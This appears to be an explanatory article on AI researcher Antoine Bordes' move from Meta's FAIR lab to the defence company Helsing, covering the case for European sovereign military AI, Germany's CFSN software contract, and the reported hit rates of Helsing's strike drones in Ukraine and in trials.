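# Antoine Bordes' move from Meta to Helsing and the case for European sovereign defence AI

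## Who is Antoine Bordes, and why did he leave Meta for Helsing?

Antoine Bordes is a French AI researcher and the chief scientist of Helsing, a Munich company that makes AI software and drones for European armed forces. He helped run Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) until 2023, and joined Helsing in March of that year, about a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He has since argued publicly that European democracies should develop their own military AI. Such AI is usually called sovereign defence AI, meaning that a state or group of states can build, run and change it without another power's permission.

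### Career before Helsing

Bordes started in physics, with an engineering degree from ESPCI Paris listed in The Org's *Antoine Bordes*, an online career profile. In 2010 he completed a doctorate in Paris in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. ActuIA's *Antoine Bordes*, a profile on a French AI news site, lists a doctoral grant in 2006 and a thesis prize in 2012 from the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the agency that buys equipment for France's armed forces.

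Before joining Facebook, he did postdoctoral work in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and held a post at CNRS, France's national research centre. During those years he wrote "Learning Structured Embeddings of Knowledge Bases" (2011) with Jason Weston, Ronan Collobert and Bengio. A knowledge base stores facts, each made of two things and a relation between them (Paris, capital of, France). The paper's method turns each thing into a list of numbers and each relation into an operation on those lists, tuned so that true facts score better than false ones. A program can then judge whether a statement nobody entered is likely to be true. In January 2026, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence chose the paper as one of the two most influential from its 2011 conference, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 award winners* (2026).

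Bordes joined Facebook in 2014 and stayed nine years, the last three as co-managing director of FAIR, according to AI-Pulse's conference biography, *Antoine Bordes*. The biography also credits him with more than 60 papers and 40,000 citations. He oversaw 600 researchers, according to *Intelligent Defense and the AI Revolution* (Prickett, 2025), a blog post for the data-storage company VAST Data.

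FAIR was an unusual lab for an advertising company to own, because its researchers wrote papers for scientific conferences, worked with universities and released much of their code. A student, a rival company or an arms manufacturer could therefore read their methods and, where the code had been released, run them, subject only to the licence.

In *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec* (2019), published by the Israeli business paper Calcalist, Bordes argued that a firm that funds only research tied to its products will miss new openings. For example, Facebook had no robotics business and could not know whether it would ever want one, but if it did, it would be ready to enter early. Other projects were even less related to Facebook's products. In one, a program learned to translate between two languages from unrelated texts. It matched groups of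 words across the two languages, made a crude translation, then translated that back to check whether it still made sense. In another, his team built a test of whether machines grasp what a six-month-old baby knows about a dropped bottle. Bordes said approvingly of one project that nobody had to know what it was for. He described it as pure science with open code, and said a start-up might find a use for it one day.

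### Helsing in March 2023

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021. Reil had studied biology and built a video-game company, NaturalMotion, and Köhler brought in his deep-learning firm, Hellsicht, according to a Sifted article reposted by BeBeez. Scherf had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and, from 2014 to 2016, a special representative in the German defence ministry, according to ICDS's *Gundbert Scherf* (2025). Much of the early money came from Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify's founder Daniel Ek. By March 2023 Helsing had operations in Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and its partners included Saab, Rheinmetall and Airbus. It sold software to governments and military hardware companies, and funded its own research instead of waiting for a state to commission it. It did not yet make weapons. Its strike drones (also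 called loitering munitions), unmanned aircraft that destroy themselves when they hit a target, came in 2024. Bordes therefore joined a software company, and his comments about joining refer to Helsing as it was then.

In a 2025 talk in Dubai, reported by Prickett, Bordes gave an example of what such software does. Modern radars keep changing their patterns and frequencies to escape detection. A fighter pilot needs to know at once which radars are active, but the signals shift too quickly for a person to sort, so a program on board the aircraft sorts them. This is part of electronic warfare, in which each side also tries to jam or deceive the other's radio, radar and navigation equipment.

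Such a program informs a pilot, who then decides what to do. By contrast, an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision, though states and lawyers dispute the exact definition. Militaries that want the software without that autonomy speak of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve any use of force before the machine carries it out. Bordes has said that the decision to fire must stay with people.

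### The reasons he gave

Helsing announced the hire on 15 March 2023. In the English press release (Helsing, 2023), Bordes said he believed in what Europe could do when it worked together, and that the company's mission and the calibre of its people had impressed him. Leaving Meta was a hard decision, he said, but with a war going on in mainland Europe he felt it was time. He also said that European democracies urgently needed to lead in defence technology, and that open societies had to master the challenge of building "ethical military-grade AI".

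Bloomberg published *Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm* (2023) the same day, based partly on an interview with Scherf. It includes two sentences from Bordes that are in neither of Helsing's releases. "The outbreak of war in Ukraine was a big driver," he said, adding that nobody should take the survival of democracies for granted.

The war is the best supported of these motives. It is the only one that explains the timing of his move, and the one he gave both in the company's text and to a news agency. New executives nearly always admire the mission and the people, and a belief in Europe would have applied equally in 2019.

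The French release of the same day differs in content from the English one. In the English text, the supporting quotation comes from Köhler, who talks about protecting democracies and about the obligation of open societies to develop such technology responsibly. In the French text, Helsing (2023) instead quoted the two heads of its French arm. Marc Fontaine, its president, took the appointment as proof that France can attract the best, and spoke of French and European sovereignty and of a decisive tactical advantage for the country's armed forces. Antoine de Braquilanges, its managing director, wanted French industry to keep its lead. The French text describes Helsing as "French and European", with Bordes running the whole group's AI from Paris, and mentions ethics only once, in Bordes' quotation.

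His quotation also differs between the two languages. In the English version, he says the need to lead is urgent for European democracies; in the French, it is urgent "pour nous" (for us). He talks about supporting work on cutting-edge AI in the English, and about helping to build a twenty-first-century defence based on software in the French. He may have written both versions himself, or a press officer may have adapted one for its readers. Either way, it would be a mistake to rely on the exact wording.

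Bordes did not use the word "sovereignty" in either release, or in the two sentences that Bloomberg printed. The word came from Fontaine and from the standard company description at the end of each release. Bordes said he wanted European democracies to lead, which is a related but weaker idea, since a country can lead in a technology and still buy parts of it from abroad. Later accounts tie his decision more closely to sovereignty. École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military must serve to defend our European democratic values* (2026), a report of a talk he gave at the French engineering school, says that he worked at Meta for nine years and then turned to questions of sovereignty. He did make the argument in that talk, telling the students that Europe cannot depend on countries that do not share its values. His 2023 statements do not establish whether it influenced his decision to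 join Helsing.

Other people have suggested motives too. De Braquilanges placed the decision within a wider movement of French engineers who want to use their tech industry skills in defence. That may be true, but he was also recruiting such engineers. Prickett writes that Bordes saw both defence and healthcare as ripe for change through AI. This is her paraphrase, though it sounds plausible for someone who had spent a decade on general methods and was looking for a place to apply them. If it is right, Bordes had a professional reason as well as the political ones, and he did not mention it in 2023.

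### What he said three years later

Bordes gave a more personal account in his talk to first-year students at École Polytechnique, which the school reported on 11 June 2026. He said that going from an American technology company to a defence firm was "a huge leap for me" because military matters had seemed very distant. He had asked himself the question that engineers now ask him when he interviews them: "What will be the applications of the technologies I am developing?" He said that a sense of responsibility drove him, and that working alongside the armed forces has strengthened it.

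In 2023 he had called joining Helsing "the obvious choice" and described leaving Meta as hard. That is compatible with his later account, since a company announcing a new vice-president has little reason to print his doubts about what the army will do with his work. But he put those doubts on the public record only three years later, in front of an audience with doubts of its own. One student had raised the fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. When Bordes said that he had once worried about the same thing and joined anyway, he was answering the student and perhaps also recruiting.

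Bordes had some contact with the French defence ministry before he joined Helsing. Its procurement agency, the DGA, helped pay for his doctorate and later gave it a prize. This does not mean he had worked on weapons. His doctorate was on statistical learning, which is as useful for sorting photographs as for military work, and he finished it thirteen years before moving to Helsing.

In 2019, one of the attractions of a piece of research had been not having to know what it was for, but at Helsing Bordes first had to ask how the work would be used, because he knew roughly what the answer would be.

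Most of Bordes' stated reasons come from Helsing's own announcement. Bloomberg adds two sentences, and the school that had invited him made the 2026 account public. In none of these sources did a journalist press him on the decision. He did not complain about Meta in any of them and called his time there a privilege, so they don't support the claim that he left out of frustration with the company.

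### From vice-president to chief scientist

Helsing hired Bordes as vice-president for artificial intelligence, to lead its AI researchers and engineers. His title seems to have changed in the summer of 2025. When Helsing announced flight tests of Centaur, its AI agent for flying fighter aircraft in air combat, on 11 June, Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* still quoted him as vice-president. On 21 July, Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), a report from Helsing's first press day, called him chief scientist. He may hold both titles, since The Org's profile lists both. École Polytechnique calls him "chief scientific officer", but Helsing (2026) used "Chief Scientist" in a release ten days before the school published its report.

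Bordes' job changed along with his title. At the press day he introduced Area 9, an internal research group with its own staff, budget and objectives, which was to reach 40 to 50 people by the end of 2025. Helsing then employed about 600 people in total, roughly the number of researchers Prickett gives for Bordes' team at FAIR. On 1 June 2026 the company presented Area 9 to the public as its advanced research division, with Centaur as its first project and robotics as its next. Bordes is therefore again running robotics research inside a company that did not start out making robots. In 2019 he had defended such work as a bet on a business that might never exist, but Area 9's stated purpose is to turn frontier research into "operational capabilities".

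At the same press day, Köhler made the case for doing this in a company. He said public universities can no longer afford state-of-the-art AI research because it requires so much computing power and a problem large enough to justify the expense, so it happens at firms like Meta, Google and Tesla. He wanted Helsing to join them. That implies a researcher leaving FAIR would still have the necessary resources, but not that they could continue to publish.

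### From a lab that published to a company that discloses little

Journalists at the press day left their phones and computers in a secure room. Most of them were interested in Area 9, but Resilience Media notes that Helsing's staff could answer few questions about it on the record. A year later the company unveiled RX-1, a robot platform for research. Page (2026) remarked in *Helsing launches Area 9 research unit and unveils European robotics platform* that the announcement included few technical details.

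Research papers from Helsing under Bordes are hard to find. Some may exist, since staff may publish with university colleagues or without publicity, but the company's release on Area 9 mentions no paper, and the prize Helsing celebrated in January 2026 was for work he did in 2011. Helsing probably has security reasons to publish little, because a published method for recognising an enemy radar would help the radar's operators.

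Some exchange with open science continues. Helsing plans to make RX-1 available to universities and robotics laboratories, starting with ETH Zurich and the French institute INRIA.

Meta has been changing too. Joelle Pineau, the head of its AI research, announced her departure in April 2025, as Fortune reported in *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach, is stepping down* (2025). The comparison here is with FAIR as Bordes knew it, when outsiders could check a result by reading the paper and often by running the code. To judge Centaur, they have to rely on Helsing's announcements and the simulated dogfight it staged for its visitors in Munich.

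## Why do Bordes and Helsing say European democracies need their own defence AI?

Bordes and Helsing's two chief executives, Torsten Reil and Gundbert Scherf, have made the case for European military AI piecemeal, mostly in answers to students and journalists. Arranged in order, their remarks form a five-step argument.

1. Europe's democracies face attack. Scherf said at the company's press day in July 2025 that they "are under attack" already, and that the founders had believed so since they met in 2020, according to Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, a report by Ukraine's national news agency.
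2. AI lets a smaller force offset an enemy's numbers. Aggressors usually rely on mass, Scherf said, and the answer is technology whose effect is 10 or 100 times greater than the resources put into it.
3. Rival powers are building it anyway. Bordes told students at École Polytechnique in June 2026 that he would be delighted if nobody ever used Helsing's autonomous systems, but that "other powers are innovating in these fields".
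4. Suppliers who do not share a state's values can refuse or constrain it. "We cannot depend on countries that do not share our values," Bordes said in the same answer.
5. So Europe must build its own. It "must learn to stand on its own", in Scherf's words. Reil added a price and a deadline: building the right teams costs a couple of billion, and a Europe that waits five to seven years will never catch up.

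The fourth step is partly a reconstruction, because Bordes said whom Europe should not depend on but did not specify what such a supplier might do.

### Where Bordes and the company differ

Scherf thinks Europeans focus too much on the risks when they talk about military AI, and he called restraint without the ability to act "nothing more than weakness". Bordes told the students that the speed of the technology is dizzying and that engineers must be careful with it. He defends the weapons as a regrettable necessity, while Scherf complains that Europe has been slow to want them.

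They also differ on how far to follow a rival. Bordes stated no exception to his rule that people must decide when to fire. According to Resilience Media, Simon Brünjes, who runs Helsing's land business, told the press day that the company's drones need a person's approval to attack, but that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question. If the enemy ignored such moral limits, he said, Europe could not let itself lose because of them. Both men treat the third step as a reason to build the technology, but for Brünjes it might also become a reason to lift a restriction on it.

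Bordes takes a milder position on dependence than Scherf. In remarks quoted by École Polytechnique, he ruled out only countries with different values, and said that Helsing trusts France, Germany, the United Kingdom "and their allies", which include the United States. The school's own summary of his position is stricter, describing it as developing the technology in Europe "without relying on third countries". Taken literally, Bordes' remarks would let a European army buy American AI, while Scherf's position would not.

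### Threat, numbers and rivals

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is enough to establish the first step in its general form. Reil went further, saying that Russia builds or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year, stores most of them, and probably does not intend them for Ukraine. He hedged the figure with "I think" and presented the inference as something "we have to assume". That is a reasonable planning assumption, because a country that fails to prepare for an attack could be conquered, which is worse than spending money on defences it never needs. But the stored tanks are weak evidence that Russia actually plans to attack another country, because an army in a long war has other reasons to keep tanks in reserve.

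The claim about numbers is harder to assess. Scherf's best example was the Black Sea, where Ukraine crippled much of Russia's fleet without a navy of its own. This shows that cheap unmanned weapons can defeat expensive ships, but not how much AI contributed. He also gave no measurement to support the factor of 10 or 100.

Helsing's planning figures suggest that the number of weapons will still matter. Its staff said that in a full-scale war the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day, or 120,000 over 60 days. They expected Russia to destroy 40 to 50% of the stocks in the first hours, so they said the army would need nearer 200,000, though a 50% loss would raise that to 240,000. Scherf calls this "autonomous mass", meaning simple airframes that a factory can build quickly, with the sophistication in the software. On this account, AI is a cheaper way to field large numbers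 of weapons. Helsing sells drones by the thousand, so it has a commercial interest in the estimate.

Russia already has strike drones, and it would still have them if Europe chose not to build any. But "anyway" implies more than this, that rivals would build the same things whatever Europe did, and Bordes gave no evidence for that. An engineer in Moscow could make the same argument by pointing to Helsing. The argument supports keeping up with rivals, especially in defences against such weapons, but it doesn't settle which weapons Europe should build.

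### Does dependence carry the risk?

Most of the argument rests on the fourth step, because without it Europe could accept the other three and simply buy what it needs.

In June 2026 a US decision cut foreign users off from some of the models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. This illustrates the risk of relying on a foreign supplier, because those users had no say in the decision. How far the same risk applies to weapons depends on how the customer gets the model. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the supplier can stop the service at once. A customer who holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can keep running it and loses only the updates. A drone that must work while the enemy jams its radio has to carry its model on board anyway. The cut-off is therefore stronger evidence about planning and analysis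 tools that run in a supplier's data centre than about the software inside a munition.

A closer military parallel is the United States' suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Scherf said Europe needs sovereignty in this same area. He called targeting "the absolute core domain in modern defence" and said Europe must be able to find targets from space in almost real time and pass them to its weapons. A European drone is of limited use if its operator depends on a foreign satellite to find targets.

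Helsing is itself a supplier that limits its customer. An Ukrinform reporter asked Brünjes whether a drone that had lost its signal could find and strike a target alone. He said it technically could, but Helsing was not giving Ukrainian forces that function because it wanted the system to stay under human control. The drone can finish an attack without a signal once an operator has approved a particular target. Helsing's reason may be good, and Brünjes did not say whether Ukraine had asked for the function. Still, a company in Munich made the choice for an army at war, even though the two share the values Bordes has in mind.

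This suggests that a buyer should judge a system by who can stop it and who can change it, not by shared values. The need to change it is particularly important for AI, and is a better reason for sovereignty than any Bordes gave at École Polytechnique. A state can stockpile artillery shells and fire them years later, whatever has happened to the supplier. But Brünjes said that conditions on the Ukrainian battlefield change about every two weeks and that Helsing has to adapt its system to them. A stockpile of drones would soon lose much of its value if nobody nearby were allowed to alter the software.

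### Whose sovereignty?

Bordes said Helsing develops its technology with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Britain is outside the European Union, so by "Europe" he means a group of allied military powers. Reil instead counts the company's EU investors, which would exclude a British fund that Bordes' definition would include.

Neither definition covers who would have control. Estonia, on the eastern flank that Reil worries about most, would probably buy from one of the three larger countries, and would need German or French consent much as Germany now needs American consent. States can avoid this dependence only by agreeing to share control, which has proved difficult even among close partners.

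The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a joint project of Germany, France and Spain to build a new fighter, accompanying drones and a "combat cloud", the software that lets aircraft, sensors and weapons share what they detect. The fighter project collapsed in June 2026 after a long feud between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault over who would lead the work, according to The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026). The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung sieht keine Fähigkeitslücke bei FCAS* (2026) reports that by September the German government was negotiating an early end to the fighter part of the programme. France and Germany are two of the three democracies that Bordes trusts, and they were not divided by a difference in values.

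### Germany's software contract

Germany responded by building a national version of the combat cloud, the Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus (CFSN). The Next Web, citing documents seen by Politico, reported on 29 June 2026 that Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing, which would write the operating system and autonomy software and deliver two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft and two ground control stations. Subcontractors included the missile maker MBDA Germany and the electronics firms Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz.

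The defence ministry had considered four main contractors, including Airbus, and concluded that only Helsing had supplied all the evidence it required. It planned to use a national-security exemption from the normal EU tender. Officials noted that giving the first step to one company contradicted the architecture's aim of freeing Germany from reliance on any single supplier. The documents also set out a second stage in 2027 without a new vote in parliament, although the Bundestag's budget committee normally has to approve any defence contract above €25 million.

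The committee approved the next stage of CFSN on 8 July, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Rüstungsprojekte für 9,5 Milliarden*. CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026), based on a text by the procurement press office, reports that the Bundeswehr's procurement office had received the source code of the operating system, MissionOSBw, from Helsing by 4 November. The report gives no date of signature, but a contract for at least part of the work was almost certainly in force by then, since an agency does not normally take delivery of software it has not ordered. *Softwarekern* also puts the project at a little over €220 million, well short of €580 million. The smaller sum may cover only the first of the two stages, and it is too early to say that Helsing has won the full amount.

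The handover of the code is the closest step so far to sovereign defence AI as defined earlier. MissionOSBw is a common base for separate modules, such as one that processes radar signals and another that flies the aircraft. Different companies can write and test these modules independently, and the armed forces can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The state holds the source code and may use, adapt and develop it for future weapons. According to CPM Defence Network, the purpose is to make the Bundeswehr less dependent on individual manufacturers, and Helsing must be one of them.

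Source code is enough to change an ordinary program, but to change a component that has learned from data, the state also needs the data, computing power and people who know how to retrain it. CPM Defence Network reports the transfer of the operating system but does not say that trained models came with it. The code also belongs to the German federal government, so France and Britain gain nothing from it unless Berlin decides to share it.

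### How European is Helsing?

Bordes' hosts at École Polytechnique reported that Helsing gives priority to European players "from funding to the board of directors". At the press day a year earlier, Reil said that Helsing's first money came from European investors, that it made sure to bring more of them into later rounds, and that EU investors still owned 80% of the company.

American investors have nevertheless been prominent in Helsing's funding. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the 2023 and 2024 rounds. Daniel Ek's fund led the €600 million round in 2025, which valued Helsing at about €12 billion. In July 2026 Helsing raised a further $1.8 billion from investors including JPMorgan Chase and the American investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq. The German aviation site that published *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026) also reported this round.

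Reil's figure could still be right, because a fund can lead a round and end up with a small holding. If the €12 billion valuation included the new money, the whole 2025 round bought 5% of the company. But his 80% is from before the largest round, and Resilience Media did not report whether it includes the founders' own shares. It also covers only ownership, while votes, board seats and veto rights can be distributed quite differently, and Reil gave no figures for those. "Priority" for Europeans is a fair description of what he reported, but "fully European", which the founders also stressed that day, is not.

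Reil said Helsing must remain independent and that he would never sell it to another company, though he left open a stock-market listing. A later board could decide otherwise, so a government that relies on Helsing is better protected by having the source code than by a promise from the chief executive.

Foreign shareholders may matter less than foreign suppliers. An American fund with a minority stake cannot, as a shareholder, forbid Germany to use its own software, but an American component can bring a weapon under US export rules, which may restrict what the buyer does with it. The record on American suppliers is mixed. In 2023 Germany ordered an AI development platform for FCAS from a consortium of IBM Deutschland (the German arm of the American company), a Rohde & Schwarz subsidiary and Helsing (Helsing, 2023).

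More recently the company has emphasised European partners. Helsing (2026) presented its work with Hensoldt on the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft, as part of a "sovereign European technology architecture". Hensoldt says that its cloud partner is Schwarz Digits, a German company, and calls the result the first completely European chain of sensors, data fusion, AI and infrastructure. That describes Hensoldt's side of the partnership, and may not cover the computers on which Helsing trains its models. The chain also doesn't include processors. American firms design most of the chips used to train advanced AI, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Unless Helsing is an exception, it depends on the United States and Taiwan for its chips.

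### The partnership with Mistral

Europe does have a supplier for one other part of the chain, large general-purpose models. In February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, Helsing announced a partnership with Mistral AI, the French developer of large language models, to work on vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and output an action. For example, if an operator tells a drone to follow the second vehicle in a column, the model has to find that vehicle in the images and produce the movements that keep it in view as the images change. According to Helsing (2025), the aim was for military equipment to understand its surroundings better, communicate naturally with operators and help them decide faster.

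Scherf and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both explained the partnership in terms of Europe's power and technological leadership. Bordes talked about robotics, efficiency and reduced risk, and about AI that complements people.

If the partnership works, Helsing will have a European source for a kind of model it might otherwise have had to get from an American company, and a decision like the one on Anthropic would hurt it less. Much of the work takes place in Area 9, Bordes' research group. There is little public evidence of progress so far. Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), published fourteen months after the announcement, repeats the original aims and reports no results.

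### Other ways to be secure

Markus Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, argues that even if dependence is dangerous, it does not follow that Europe must build everything itself. In *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?*, a speech he gave in Brussels, he said Europe's problem is "not primarily a sovereignty crisis" but a crisis of relevance. He accepts some forms of digital sovereignty, but thinks Europe will miss its chance if it waits until it can reproduce every layer of the technology. He would rather see it remove regulatory barriers and build on its strengths in science, design and engineering.

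Meta benefits if Europeans keep buying its products, and Reinisch's example of a harmful rule was about batteries in smart glasses. That example doesn't help much in judging whether an army can do without its supplier. His point about layers is still good, and Helsing's reliance on other companies' chips illustrates it. He also agrees with Reil that delay is the main danger, but they disagree about whether using American technology would save Europe time or trap it in dependence.

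Airbus has taken a middle course. It bought two Valkyrie uncrewed aircraft from the American manufacturer Kratos and is fitting them with its own mission software, which Airbus (2026) calls sovereign. It aims to offer the German air force a working system by 2029. The buyer would get an existing aircraft and keep European control of the software, which needs changing most often, but would still depend on an American partner for the airframe. Helsing cannot easily dismiss this approach, because Scherf himself holds that software matters more than the platform.

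In July 2026 Hensoldt, Helsing's partner on the all-European CA-1, also joined the team with which Boeing is offering Germany its MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Hensoldt, 2026). Working with both sides makes business sense for a sensor maker. It also keeps open Germany's option of relying on a NATO ally, which might bring earlier delivery but carries the risk that Scherf warns about.

Within Europe, the dispute is over how much to concentrate funding in a few companies. Niklas Köhler, Helsing's third founder, said that the EU spreads its money across countries and refuses to pick champions, so small specialist firms look competitive for a few years until an American company with far more resources wipes them out. He is probably right that fragmentation hurts European firms, though his own company is the obvious candidate for champion. A single champion would also recreate inside Europe the dependence on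 one supplier that German officials had noticed in CFSN.

Researchers at Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute, proposed in 2026 that Europe combine start-ups with established arms makers under explicit governance. CFSN already combines the two, with Helsing leading older firms such as MBDA. Explicit governance would require Germany to settle in writing who may retrain the models, who may see the data, and what happens to both if Helsing changes owners.

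## What has Helsing built, and how has it performed in Ukraine?

According to the investment-research firm Sacra, Helsing's original business, software, now includes Cirra, which does the kind of radar sorting that Bordes described in Dubai, and Lura, which searches underwater sound for submarines. Helsing needs manufacturers as partners for this kind of work. Its partnership with Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, has lasted and led to the test flights of Centaur. Its partnership with Rheinmetall, a large German arms maker, ended in 2024, and the two companies now compete for drone orders.

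In the same year, Helsing agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, which it developed with the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy, Odessa Journal reported. Germany paid for them and Ukraine's defence ministry oversaw the contract, according to Mukherjee's *Helsing scales up HX-2 strike drones production for Ukraine* (2025). Helsing unveiled its own design, the HX-2, in December 2024 and announced 6,000 for Ukraine two months later. The company says the HX-2 weighs 12 kg, flies at up to 220 km/h and has a range of up to 100 km.

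Ukraine at first received Helsing's drones much faster than it used them. In July 2025, Simon Brünjes of Helsing said that Ukrainian forces had used "several hundred" of the 1,950 HF-1s delivered, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025). Helsing's German factory was then making 450 HX-2s a month. The company says it has sent Ukraine thousands of HX-2s since the start of 2026 (Helsing, 2026). Military Embedded Systems reported that it also plans a factory in West Virginia to make more than 2,000 a month, which is somewhat at odds with the founders' description of Helsing as fully European.

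### Who does what on a mission

A reporter watched an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (3 July 2026). The crew flew in March. A technician and an electrician fitted the wings and prepared the catapult, while a pilot and a navigator worked at laptops in a shelter.

The HX-2 usually flies towards a target that a reconnaissance drone's crew has already found, but its software can also pick one out by itself. The pilot has to confirm the choice, and the drone then flies the rest of the way autonomously. The crew's commander, who goes by the call sign Black, said the software still can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. Besides its moral purpose, the pilot's check can therefore keep a drone from being wasted on a wreck.

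The drone can finish an approved attack without a radio link. According to Euromaidan Press, it can also navigate without satellite signals by using a downward camera to compare the ground with stored maps. Neither ability helps if the link fails before the pilot has confirmed the target, because nobody can then approve the attack, so human control is a military disadvantage in that situation. Black said that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. In July 2026 Helsing said the drone could engage targets "independently of hostile electronic warfare measures", which is credible for the final approach but not for the whole mission.

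### The reports of early 2026

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to Kyiv Post's account of the findings, about 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's stores, and only 25% of HX-2s had launched successfully in front-line tests. According to the presentation, both models also lacked the components for all three of their planned AI functions: mid-flight guidance, guidance on the final approach and visual target acquisition.

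A spokeswoman for the ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Helsing said it did not know of the document and denied that the HX-2 had a high failure rate at take-off. Bloomberg had also interviewed five people familiar with the drones. Three sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult, according to *WELT*, Militarnyi's summary of the German press reports. If they were right, the 25% figure is little evidence of how the drone performs in the air.

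The missing functions are more serious for a company that sells AI. In July 2025 Brünjes had said that the HF-1 stays locked onto a target despite electronic countermeasures, which the presentation contradicts. Black's crew did have target recognition in March 2026, so Helsing may have added it since. If the functions were absent in 2025, that year's results reflect the airframe, catapult and radio, and are poor evidence about Helsing's AI.

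Die Welt then reported that the HX-2 had hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, citing a Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry. Politico published the same figures, citing internal ministry information, in an article that ECCI reposted as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Both reports probably used the same data, so the second adds little confirmation. Most failures were technical, including unstable video and limits in target acquisition, and Russian countermeasures caused only a minority.

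Helsing (2026) replied to Bloomberg that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for front-line use after the tests, that more than six units wanted to order it, and that the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. Bloomberg's report that Ukraine was holding off on new orders could still be true, because a unit can want a drone that its government has not ordered. Helsing also cited hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya.

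### How much can 14 missions show?

Helsing objected that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. Five hits in 14 is 36%, but a drone with a much better or worse true hit rate could produce the same result by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. In the Wilson method, a rate *p* belongs to the interval if the observed 5/14 lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

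|5/14 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/14)

Solving for *p* gives a range of about 16% to 61%. This rules out a hit rate near 100% for those drones under those conditions, but the weapon could be bad or could hit more often than it misses. The formula also assumes that the missions were independent. If a faulty catapult or a bad software version spoiled several at once, the range would be wider.

The 25% launch rate and the 36% hit rate may come from different tests, and the 14 missions may already include failed launches, so it would be wrong to multiply the two rates and conclude that 9% of drones hit a target.

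DW's reporter saw one mission. The motor failed to start at first, and although the crew got the drone into the air on the second attempt, they gave up when clouds made navigation difficult. On the next deployment, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck and filmed it from a reconnaissance drone. The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, said that the HF-1 had also done badly at first, but that Helsing had improved it and it now hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. He gave no sample size. His figure shows that Helsing can fix a weapon after complaints, but the HF-1 is a simpler drone, so the figure doesn't show that the HX-2 already hits as often.

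### Test ranges and the front line

Results from outside the war are much better. RBC-Ukraine's *Germany supplying Ukraine with drones similar to Russia's Lancet* (2025) reports results from German trials, as does Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, which cites Germany's highest-ranking soldier, Carsten Breuer. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) covers a US Army exercise in Lithuania. Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026) gives Helsing's own figure for a European Defence Agency trial in Portugal. Soldiers at the front also gave a favourable estimate in a Ukrainian state-media video, described in DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*.

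| Setting | Reported | Drone | Result | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line launch tests | January 2026 | HX-2 | 25% launched | not given | Kyiv Post |
| Front line | early 2026 | HX-2 | 5 hits (36%) | 14 | Militarnyi, ECCI |
| Front line, Pokrovsk | July 2026 | HF-1 | over 50% hit | not given | DW |
| Front line | undated | HX-2 | about 80% of launched drones hit | not given | DraftIDF |
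| German comparative trials | November 2025 | HX-2 | 17 successful launches in a row | 17 | RBC-Ukraine |
| German tests | December 2025 | HX-2 | over 90% hit | not given | Kohanets and Frolova |
| US Army exercise, Lithuania | June 2026 | HX-2 | 15 hits (88%), 2 near misses | 17 | Army Recognition |
| EU trial, Portugal | October 2026 | HX-2 | "100% strike rate" | not given | Rozouvan |

The Lithuanian result has a 95% interval of about 66% to 97%, which does not overlap with the interval for the 14 missions in Ukraine, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The conditions differed, and the drones may have too, since the Americans flew theirs months later, after Helsing had had time to make changes.

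The rates also count different things. A crew at the front has to assemble the drone, launch it, keep the link, find the target in any weather and hit it, while the enemy tries to stop them. Testers may measure only the last step. Suppose that 80% of drones launch, 70% of those reach the target area with a working link, and 95% of those hit the target. The testers can truthfully report a 95% hit rate, but the crew's success rate is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 53%. The soldiers' 80% figure is also partial, because it leaves out drones that never launched.

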